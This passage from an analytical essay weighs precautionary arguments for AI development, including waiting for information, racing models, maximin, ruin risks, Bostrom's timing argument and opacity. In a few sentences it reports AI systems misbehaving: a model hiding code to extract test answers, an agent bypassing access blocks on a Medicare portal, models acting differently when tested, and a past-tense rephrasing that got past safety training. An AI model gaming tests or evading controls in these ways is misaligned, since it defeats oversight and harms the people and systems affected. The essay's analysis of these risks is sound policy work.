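where δ is the weight she gives to the second period. If she could learn nothing, the limit would be only *b*/*d*. (Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own equations lead to a plus.)

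For example, suppose *b* is 10, *d* is 40 and δ is 1. The prospect of learning then raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from 25% to 40%. A planner who thinks harm is 30% likely expects to lose 2 in the first period, but she has a 70% chance of finding that AI is harmless and gaining 10 in the second. The trial therefore has an expected value of 5.

If people cannot stop using AI once they start, the chance to learn about its harm through use should make optimists more cautious and pessimists more willing to try it. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 20% would adopt AI fully if she could learn nothing. If she might learn more, she should start at two-thirds of full use, so that less use is locked in if AI proves harmful. A planner who puts the probability at 28% would otherwise refuse AI, but should try it at about 43% of full use to find out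 whether she is wrong. If a laboratory could discover the harm instead, the pessimist would have no reason to start early, but the optimist would still have a reason to hold back.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's article, concludes that when people can learn only from real use, the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" and there is no reason to delay. This conclusion goes further than the model, in which an optimist facing an irreversible choice still has a reason to wait. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* is closer to the model. It recommends small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

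How much people can learn about AI's harms without using it depends on the harm. Laboratories already screen drugs and building materials before people use them, and Gans thinks the same could work for AI in those fields. Laboratory testing works less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. A laboratory might find that students with a chatbot lose motivation, but miss that they learn more from personalised teaching over several years. Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms of this kind, such as lost jobs and misinformation. His argument is weak for the pathogen question because the clearest signal from real use would be an attack.

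*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning in one model. A company can expand a technology but never shrink it. A regulator caps how far the company may go in each period and adjusts later caps according to what people learn from use or from the passage of time. The company may know more than the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm than society does.

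Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other limit guarantees society a better worst-case result than the adjustable cap, whatever the company knows and however keen it is on risk. They reason that the company will stay below the cap only if it has learned something worrying, and then its restraint benefits everyone else too. The regulator therefore only has to stop it from going too fast. The adjustable cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

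The proof holds only if the company is less cautious than society. A company might instead be too timid, perhaps for fear of lawsuits, and its restraint would then bring no such benefit. The model has only one company, and Koh and Sanguanmoo do not settle where the caps should be or who should set them. In hindsight, they think the 2023 call for a six-month pause was premature, because more powerful models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This is a fair example of learning by doing, but a good record is little evidence about the risk of an unprecedented disaster, as with *Challenger*'s nine successful launches.

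### Delay without progress

An extra year is useful only if someone uses it to find or reduce the danger. If the developer set its model aside for a year without testing it, *q* would be zero, and the developer would give up 10 and gain nothing.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examined this problem for proposals to slow down the most advanced AI. A company divides its computing power among its customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling, and that no stage of development will come more than a year late, since a rival might catch up by then.

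The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how much such research reduces the risk. Gan therefore bases the numbers on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI development. In this scenario, the final model's risk without safety research would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the research would have to halve the risk almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take a little over 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, or 30 with the permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, it could not bring the risk down to the ceiling even in 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

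If the company is productive enough, it could do only safety research at first and then develop its models at the original pace. Computing power keeps growing during the delay, so development later takes a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety. At the lowest productivity at which Gan's version of this plan fulfills both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's own figure, so people who think catastrophe is much less likely will expect a smaller benefit from the same delay.

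Slowing down can also do harm in this model. Moving to a stronger AI system creates a risk that depends on the size of the step, regardless of pace. Keeping a system in use creates another risk that builds up every month. If a company takes longer over each step and learns nothing in the meantime, the total risk goes up.

### Rivals who release anyway

While the developer waits, a rival may publish an equally capable model with the same danger. The harm would then happen whatever the developer did, and it might as well publish its own model the following year. In that case waiting is worth 10 − 16 = −6 on average. If *r* is the probability that the rival publishes, and the developer would otherwise learn the truth and act on it, waiting is worth

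8(1 − r) − 6r = 8 − 14r

Publishing now is still worth 4, assuming two releases do no more harm than one, so waiting is better only if *r* is below about 0.29. The rival may be making the same calculation, and each company may publish because it expects the other to.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies this reasoning to an extreme case. In its model, two players race to build artificial general intelligence, which could do any mental work that people can. The winner takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. Each player suffers the ruin whichever of them causes it, so that loss cancels out when a player compares leading with following. As a result, the players do not slow down, however large the catastrophe would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which they go ahead despite expecting a net loss.

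The harm also cancels out in the release example when the rival is certain to publish. The average harm of 16 appears in the value of publishing now (20 − 16) and in the value of waiting (10 − 16), so only the benefits differ. But the harm cancels completely only if the rival will go ahead whatever the player does. Tan defends this assumption for a race already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide before the race begins. In that model, the players can keep holding back if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first.

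Tan proposes making players liable for the harm they cause, or sharing the prize so that coming second is less terrible. Sharing the prize seems more promising because, as Tan acknowledges, nobody could collect damages after human extinction. The threat of paying for smaller disasters might still make companies more careful.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, let each company respond to what the other does. Two companies keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop, and the most advanced one determines the risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where

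proportional gain in profit from advancing = risk of disaster

with the gain calculated as though the rival were standing still. A company at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Competition still tends to carry the technology further than a single company would take it, but not without limit.

If companies are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes. Both will also keep going if each thinks it likely that the other would never stop, but with enough trust, two rational companies almost always stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make the outcome worse because each company is tempted to let the other stop first.

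Fudenberg and Koh quote two chief executives who seem to be in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Reliable ways to check on rivals could therefore do more for precaution than better arguments about the size of the danger. If neither company in the release example published this year, both could wait for the test results. The model is less helpful after a release, because in it the danger comes from developing the technology and ends when development stops, while published weights would remain available.

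### Steps that can be reversed

If someone can reverse a step easily and in time, avoiding it has no quasi-option value. The choice stays open either way, and taking the step may be the quickest way to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies considering buying AI systems. Full deployment is irreversible because the company cannot recover the money it spends, while waiting teaches it nothing about how AI would work in its own offices. A pilot costs little and lets the company find out. A developer can make a similar compromise by running a model on its own servers and offering it to a small group of users.

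A series of small steps does not always keep a choice open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work on three requirements: the company must have a credible right to act later, its possible loss must be limited, and it must have a real decision left to make. If a developer hosts its model for a year but has already promised to publish the weights on a fixed date, it has only postponed the release. A developer can also lose the choice gradually if hospitals and businesses come to rely so heavily on its hosted model that the developer would hesitate to switch it off even after finding a serious danger.

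## Acting on catastrophic risks without probabilities

Every calculation about waiting assumed a probability, such as a 20% chance that the developer's model is dangerous. The pathogen tests do not provide one, and experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ enormously. The choice of estimate nearly determines the policy. Some philosophers and risk theorists have therefore looked for arguments for precaution that do not require a trustworthy probability.

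### Choosing the least bad worst case

The best-known of these arguments uses maximin, the decision rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To apply it, the developer only has to list and rank the possible outcomes. If the worst result of publishing the weights is an epidemic and the worst result of withholding them is that people go without a useful model, a developer following maximin would withhold them.

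Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is one unit better, even if the worst case has only a 1% chance of occurring.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used criteria from John Rawls to say when maximin is nonetheless reasonable. He set four conditions:

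1. Decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only extremely insecure ones.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. A homeowner pays a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a loss she could not bear.

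Advanced AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities, at least for catastrophes, though not for harms such as wrong drug doses, which a health service can count. But even a wide range of estimates contains information that maximin does not use. Someone who believes that the chance of disaster is between 10% and 75% thinks it is much higher than one in a million.

An epidemic or human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but maximin also requires an option that avoids such an outcome, and there may not be one. If a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, the worst case is an epidemic whether or not the developer publishes. The same is true if withholding AI could allow a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer either option.

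The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Giving up advanced AI could mean giving up cures for common diseases, a much greater loss than an insurance premium. Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This interpretation makes maximin reasonable for anyone who already sees extinction as such an outcome, but it will not persuade people who would accept some risk of extinction for a large enough benefit.

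The condition is easier to meet when the choice is narrower. A developer that offers hosted access instead of publishing a model's weights gives up only the extra benefits of open weights, such as researchers' freedom to study and adapt the model. Those benefits may be considerable, but they are much smaller than all the benefits AI could bring. Maximin is therefore a stronger argument against some open-weight releases than against AI as a whole, provided that hosting prevents the worst outcome.

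A rival rule, minimax regret, takes lost benefits into account. The decision-maker works out how much worse off each option could leave her than the correct choice would have, and picks the option for which this greatest possible regret is smallest. In the earlier release example, publishing now brought 20 if the model was safe and −60 if it was dangerous, and never publishing brought 0. The greatest possible regret is 60 for publishing and 20 for not publishing, so both rules favour not publishing. If a safe model brought 100 instead, the regret for not publishing would rise to 100 and minimax regret would favour publishing. Maximin would still rule out publishing, however large the benefit. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, defends maximin as the properly precautionary rule because taking precautions means avoiding the worst.

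Gardiner thinks his version matches people's intuitions about clear cases of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match those intuitions better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) accepts worst-case reasoning but bases it on aversion to risk instead of dislike of unknown probabilities. It also allows for views that give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. Suppose the developer puts the chance of danger at 20% but weighs the bad outcome as though it were 30%. Publishing now would then be worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4, compared with +4 on the ordinary calculation. This approach is more moderate than maximin, but the developer again needs a probability.

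### Repeated small chances of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve the principle for risks of *ruin*, meaning losses from which a whole system cannot recover. A gambler who has lost his entire fortune cannot win it back, because he has nothing left to bet. For harm that stays local, however serious, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

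Their argument is that small chances of ruin add up. If each release of a model independently carries a probability *p* of ruin, the probability of ruin over *n* releases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of total ruin, the cumulative chance is about 9.5% after 100 releases, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. Anyone who accepts one release because the gamble looks reasonable has the same reason to accept the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

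The 63% figure assumes that the risk from each release is independent. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that models of this kind can cause ruin, and that if they can, the first release will do it. The other 999 releases then add no risk, and the total stays at 0.1%. Real models probably fall between these two cases. They share training methods and much of their data, so some dangers are common to all of them, but each also reaches new users and connects to new tools.

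The total risk also depends on whether the risk per release stays constant. If developers learn from each release and make the next one 1% less risky, the total never exceeds about 10%. If growing abilities make each release 1% more risky than the last, the total reaches 63% after only about 240 releases. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and a long record of safe releases would not settle the question. By the rule of three, a thousand releases without ruin would only exclude a constant risk above about 0.3% per release, three times the 0.1% in the example.

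Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on the value of *p*. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite, so any probability of ruin above zero gives an infinite expected harm that no finite benefit can outweigh. This argument is too broad, because it gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin the same weight as a one-in-ten chance. If withholding AI also carries some chance of ruin, perhaps from an engineered pandemic, both options have infinite expected harm and the calculation cannot rank them. Taleb and colleagues treat some risks as practically zero because the earth has survived natural variation for three billion years, but that record covers neither AI nor engineered pandemics.

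Much therefore depends on which dangers qualify. Taleb and colleagues ask whether harm could spread through a connected system, which they think people can establish without knowing exactly what the harm would be. They judged that genetically modified organisms could cause global harm and needed severe limits, while the harm from nuclear energy was comparatively limited. Many readers would rank those two the other way round. Copied weights and pathogens can both spread across the world, but this shows only that some harm could be global, not that the developer's model would cause any.

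### The objection that precaution forbids every option

Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle does not guide people towards safety, because every option carries risks. A rule against anything that might cause serious harm would forbid a developer to publish a model's weights, since someone might misuse them. It would also forbid delaying release, since patients whom the model could have helped might die, and offering hosted access, since that could concentrate power in the developer's hands.

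Sunstein thinks people rarely notice this paralysis because they pay attention to some risks and neglect others. An epidemic caused by AI would be new and easy to picture. Deaths from ordinary diseases are familiar, and nobody can identify the people an earlier treatment would have saved.

The number of such deaths could be large. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). If AI led to treatments that prevented just 1% of these deaths, getting the treatments six months later would mean about 310,000 more deaths. The 1% is only an illustration, and delaying a model by six months might not delay a treatment by as much. Bostrom expects all but the most advanced AI systems to reduce death rates slowly, because new medicines have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

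### Bostrom's case for accepting large risks

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work helped make human extinction from AI a serious subject of research. In his 2026 paper, he mostly favours building superintelligence (AI that would far surpass people) fairly soon. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may die during surgery but will die of the disease without it.

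His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence went well, it could defeat ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone instead, launching it at once increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%, largely because the calculation assumes superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

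Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%.

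The recommendations also depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If safety research makes no progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk. If people discount future years of life by a modest 3% annually, the best choice at a 50% risk is never to launch.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before deploying it, because researchers can make faster progress once they have the system to study. He warns that a badly managed pause could come too early and discredit later warnings, push work underground or into military programmes, or require an oppressive system of control. He also says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

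One reason to resist the conclusion is that the model counts only average years of life. It therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Few people would think the second plan worthwhile. As Bostrom acknowledges, the model also leaves out everyone who would be born later. Extinction would prevent those people from ever living, while a delay of some decades would take little from them.

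In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to the exclusion of future people and the absence of any discussion of consent. He thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a small risk of dying soon. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. This is a strong objection to a company deciding for everyone, but it does not show what the majority would choose. The old and the sick might reasonably vote differently from the young.

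Bostrom and Taleb's group disagree about whose ruin matters. Bostrom considers individuals, who will all die without some medical breakthrough, so caution offers them no safe option. Taleb and colleagues let people gamble with their own lives but hold policymakers responsible for the survival of society, which can outlast its members. On their view, nobody may risk that survival to lengthen individual lives. Neither argument has much bearing on the developer's next model, which will not abolish ageing. Delaying that model for a year would deprive people of whatever it would have done for them in that year.

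### Steel's reply to the paralysis objection

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, answers Sunstein by restricting which precautions the principle can recommend. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, people can choose different versions of the principle for different situations, but each version must meet two requirements, which Steel together calls proportionality. *Consistency* means that a version must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. *Efficiency* means that it must prefer less costly precautions to more costly ones.

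Suppose this version of the principle requires avoiding or restricting anything with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. A permanent worldwide ban on models like the developer's would close the route that runs through the model's weights. But the ban might have its own plausible routes to catastrophe, such as the secret military programmes that Bostrom fears or the loss of defences against a natural pandemic. If those are as well supported as the pathogen threat, the ban fails the consistency test. Its supporters could demand stronger evidence before counting such side effects, but they would then have to demand equally strong evidence about pathogens, and the developer's ambiguous tests might not meet that standard.

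A one-year delay by one developer passes the test more easily. It could lead to deaths if the model would have been useful in medicine, but it is hard to see how it could lead to a catastrophe. This answers Sunstein's objection for the developer, because the harm condition now requires a catastrophe, whereas before any serious harm was enough. Someone who regards thousands of preventable deaths as a catastrophe will not accept that answer, but could still ask whether a year's delay could plausibly cause that many.

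People usually lose less under hosted access than under delay because they can use the model. Under the efficiency requirement, the developer should therefore prefer hosting, but only if it also passes the consistency test. If a user could get around the filters and obtain the dangerous instructions, or a thief could copy the weights, hosting would still leave a plausible route to catastrophe. The developer would then have to improve its filters and security, or wait. Under Steel's reply, the developer should thus choose hosting if it closes the dangerous route, delay if hosting does not, and a ban only if nothing milder works and the ban itself passes the consistency test.

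This is a good answer to the claim that precaution must forbid everything, but the developer still has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how much evidence makes a route plausible. Steel's consistency requirement only prevents the developer from applying a lower standard to the dangers of the model than to the dangers of the precaution.

### How plausible a threat must be

Without a minimum standard, any possibility of catastrophe, however small, is enough to forbid an activity. In 2002, Neil Manson considered this "catastrophe principle" and compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires, even if God probably does not exist.

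A standard reply to Pascal is that one can imagine other gods, such as one who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. Manson argues that one can equally imagine a precaution causing a catastrophe. For example, the developer might withhold its model, and a frustrated researcher might then build a worse one that ends the world. If mere possibility is enough to justify a precaution, this scenario is as strong a reason against delay as the pathogen threat is against release.

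Defenders of precaution have mostly accepted that they need a threshold. Hopster, who writes on precaution and climate change, says that people should not take measures against just any catastrophe someone can imagine. He lists several names for this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Gardiner's "realistic outcomes", but these names don't specify where the threshold lies.

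In his version of the precautionary principle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. Such arguments might show that the threat fits what people already know, resembles other cases, or has a precedent. He distinguishes plausibility from a minimum probability. A threat can have a clear mechanism and still be very unlikely.

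The pathogen threat meets this standard fairly well. Scientists know that pathogens can cause epidemics and that written instructions can help people do laboratory work. It is less clear whether this particular model would help an attacker enough to make a difference. A takeover by misaligned AI is less well supported because its last steps have no precedent, though some of the earlier ones do. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code to extract the answers to METR's tests, and another OpenAI agent bypassed the blocks on the Medicare portal. These incidents make it more plausible that an AI system would evade controls, but do not show that one could defeat every attempt to stop it. A threat from a model that only writes limericks would fail the standard, because such a model has no known way of ending civilisation.

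A minimum *probability* creates a different problem, because small risks accumulate. If a regulator ignored any release with less than a 1 in 500 chance of ruin, it would ignore all 1,000 releases in the earlier example, even though together they had a 63% chance of ending in ruin. It should apply the threshold to the total risk from a policy of permitting such releases.

A regulator might also give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones, as the German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed. Critics reply that systematically discounting evidence of safety would distort people's beliefs and eventually do more harm than good. A regulator can avoid this by estimating the danger as accurately as possible and being cautious only in its decision, requiring less certainty before it acts.

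### False alarms in environmental regulation

If regulators act on plausible but unproven threats, some of those threats will turn out not to exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, investigated how often this had happened. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases in which someone had alleged excessive regulation of a health or environmental risk.

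They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and scientists had later become highly confident (at least 67% sure) that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge this, they relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and on the research literature if there was neither.

Only four of the 88 cases met the definition. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest were mainly scares that no regulator had acted on, cases where critics had looked at only one of several hazards, and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.

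The most instructive of the four is the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. After twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain resembling the deadly flu of 1918, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated before the campaign ended, but the epidemic never came. The campaign caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until clearer signs of an epidemic appeared, but officials feared that they could not then distribute it in time. Stockpiling would have kept the choice open with less harm and expense, much as hosted access might for the developer. The officials' worry was still reasonable, because a stored vaccine would have been useless if it reached people too late.

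The other false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra corn against a crop disease that did not return. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of a false alarm is no reason to avoid justified precaution.

This conclusion goes beyond their evidence. The 88 cases are a list of complaints rather than a sample of precautionary rules, so 4 out of 88 does not measure how often such rules are false alarms. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes much of what worries critics such as Sunstein. It does not cover a restriction on something that scientists are only 60% sure is harmless, or a precaution against one danger that creates another. The American economist John Graham argues that caution about nuclear power left the United States more dependent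 on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that nuclear plants were also expensive and produced dangerous waste, but that does not show that the caution did no harm.

A medicine that a rule stopped anyone from developing could not easily appear on such a list either. The publisher, the European Environment Agency, also had its own view, and the same volume attributes much of the opposition to precaution to "vested interests" and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence. These limitations do not show that the 84 reclassified cases were false alarms. The review is good evidence that critics' favourite examples are often poor ones, but it is of little use for estimating how often precaution against AI would be mistaken.

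### Resilience instead of prediction

Some critics would replace the precautionary principle altogether. In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed a *proactionary principle*, which treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. He also wanted them to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, which is fair and in line with Steel's efficiency requirement. But reversing the burden of proof doesn't solve the problem of inconclusive tests. It only shifts the loss to the public from the developer, who bears it under the Wingspread Statement.

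Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, made a more thorough case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, or preventing particular dangers in advance, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, so much of what they spend on anticipation goes toward dangers that never arrive. Money, knowledge and spare capacity are useful against nearly any danger. Societies also learn from small failures, and a rule against trying anything without proof of safety would prevent that learning. The swine flu campaign fits his argument well, since a better-funded health service would have been useful whether or not the epidemic came.

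Wildavsky was less reliable about individual dangers. One of his later books was a main source for Hansen and Tickner's list, and they count him among those who wrongly dismissed acid rain. His general argument does not depend on such cases, and he accepted that anticipation makes sense for dangers people can predict with confidence. His argument is harder to apply to dangers that people cannot predict and could not survive, because trial and error requires survivors who can learn from the error. Taleb and colleagues would agree with Wildavsky about small failures, since they also favour local tinkering, but they make an exception for ruin.

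Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, applied this approach to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They therefore recommend policies that would be useful whether or not the more alarming predictions are right, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organizations, because such restrictions are hard to enforce and could leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. For example, an email provider can block fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them.

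For the pathogen threat, this would mean screening DNA orders, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling treatments. These measures also protect people against natural epidemics and attackers who never use AI, so they are worth having even if the developer's model is harmless. Governments and other organisations can adopt them without judging how the model works. But the measures have to be in place before the attack, and outside organisations may be no better prepared than the Australian government was for the Medicare breach.

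Resilience and precaution can also support each other. Once governments have built these defences, the developer might reasonably publish a model that it should keep on its servers until then.

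## Whether opacity alone justifies precaution

The arguments for precaution so far all began with a feared harm, such as an epidemic. *Accountability of Generative AI* (Nakao, 2025), a three-page workshop paper by a researcher at Fujitsu and the University of Tokyo, begins with opacity instead. Nakao asks what society should do if nobody can ever explain why generative models produce their outputs.

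### Nakao's argument

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Even experts cannot fully trace why a generative model gave a particular output.
2. To answer for an output, someone must be able to explain why the system produced it.
3. If transparency proves impossible, nobody will be able to answer for the outputs in that sense.
4. Society must then either prohibit the technology or go on using it without explanations.
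5. Going on means treating it like the natural forces that people already use but only partly understand.
6. The precautionary principle is how people avoid harm from using such forces, so they should apply it to generative AI too.

Nakao calls the result "artificially created nature", a metaphor for something that people have made but cannot fully understand. People have not agreed on how much of its risk is acceptable, so Nakao wants ordinary citizens to help decide.

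Nakao's paper contains no experiment, and its conclusion depends on whether explanation methods succeed. If they do, Nakao would hold people accountable for generative AI as they are for other software. Read literally, the argument applies only once someone has shown that transparency is impossible, which may never happen. This condition is odd because the precautionary principle is meant for decisions that cannot wait for scientific certainty.

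Whether a model's opacity is permanent or temporary matters less to a developer deciding this year whether to proceed or wait. Current explanation methods reveal only part of what a model computes, and *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a synthesis of earlier reviews, describes the available tools as immature. The developer lacks the same knowledge today in either case, though waiting is worth more if better methods are coming.

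Step 2 faces a different objection, because people can be held responsible for things they cannot explain. A dog's owner can be made to pay for a bite without knowing why the dog bit, and a law could make a developer pay for a wrong drug dose whatever caused it. Nakao limits the claim to explaining, so it does not follow that victims have nobody to pursue. Victims would still want more than compensation for harms that money cannot repair.

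The comparison with nature is also too favourable to generative AI. Sailors could rely on the tides long before Newton explained them because the tides followed a regular pattern, but a developer can replace a hosted model overnight. Nakao points out that when a model's outputs change, outsiders have trouble telling whether their own prompts or the company's update caused the change. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which tides cannot do. Finally, developers choose to build their models and can profit from releasing them, so they should not use the comparison to treat their models' failures as natural disasters.

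### The chemical plant and the medicine

Nakao illustrates precaution with two cases. If people notice harmful changes around a chemical plant, the plant should stop at once, even if nobody has proved the cause. A new medicine should stay off the market until trials show that it is safe, even if there are no signs of harm. Nakao does not choose between these approaches for generative AI. The choice depends on how a developer releases its system.

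The plant rule works if people notice the harm early, someone can stop it, and the damage done in the meantime is bearable. A hosted chatbot meets these conditions for many harms. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o, and a health service could find a rise in wrong drug doses in its logs. But the first visible sign of the pathogen threat might be an epidemic, and switching off the chatbot would not end it. A developer could therefore run most of the service under the plant rule and block a few dangerous subjects until it had evidence that answering was safe.

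The plant rule is useless for an open-weight release because there is nothing to switch off. The medicine rule fits better but may be too lenient. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes how American regulators require laboratory tests and supervised human trials before approving a drug, and continued surveillance afterwards, because no trial reveals every effect. Surveillance is useful because regulators can withdraw the drug, and patients' leftover pills eventually run out. Copied weights don't run out, so a developer that publishes weights should be more confident beforehand than a drug company needs to be.

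An agent with access to outside systems can do damage weeks before anyone notices, as the Medicare breach showed, so stopping at the first sign of harm may be too late. Drug approval offers a better model. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and a developer could likewise clear an agent for one task with narrow permissions, such as reading public statistics, and widen them as evidence accumulates. The permissions would have to be enforced in a way the agent couldn't bypass, since the Medicare agent got around the barriers it met.

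A developer could also require a person to approve each action. Wood and Rebera think people with good judgment can use opaque systems responsibly, but they warn that human involvement does not guarantee control. The person may not understand the system, may trust it too readily, or may be too slow, as anyone would be in high-frequency trading. Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a finite resource. That suggests saving human approval for irreversible actions, because someone who approves hundreds of trivial steps a day will soon stop reading them.

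### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine also gives reason to doubt that explanation matters so much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Some bioethicists conclude that patients would suffer if hospitals chose an AI system that doctors could explain over a more accurate but opaque one.

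The argument that testing can justify using an opaque system is persuasive when the system has one job. Suppose a program examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Researchers can compare thousands of its results with correct diagnoses, then test whether patients do better when clinics use it. If they do, a clinic has good reason to use the program without knowing how it works.

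Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model has no defined use or population of users. A trial of lithium supports giving certain doses to people with a certain illness. A trial in which 1,000 patients asked a chatbot about their medicines would support letting similar patients ask similar questions, but it wouldn't show how the chatbot handles questions about pathogens. Doctors can often apply a drug trial's results to somewhat older patients because human bodies have a lot in common. Applying the chatbot trial's results even to slightly different questions is risky, because putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around a model's safety training.

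The bioethicists' argument also requires hospitals to use each system only for the tasks for which researchers have tested it. It therefore supports opaque tools with narrow uses, but not an opaque system that people may use for anything.

The developer could test for the particular danger, for example by asking novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure, half of them with the model's help, and comparing how many in each group succeed. This would be much better evidence than another set of exam questions, and it wouldn't require anyone to explain how the model works. But it would measure the average help to those novices, and a real attacker might be more skilled, more patient or better at getting around refusals.

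### Models that people can understand

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather avoid opaque models where the stakes are high (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). She argues that a separate explanation of a model can never be completely faithful, because an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, users cannot know whether to trust it in a given case.

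Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about equally well. (COMPAS is a slightly awkward example, because Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it.)

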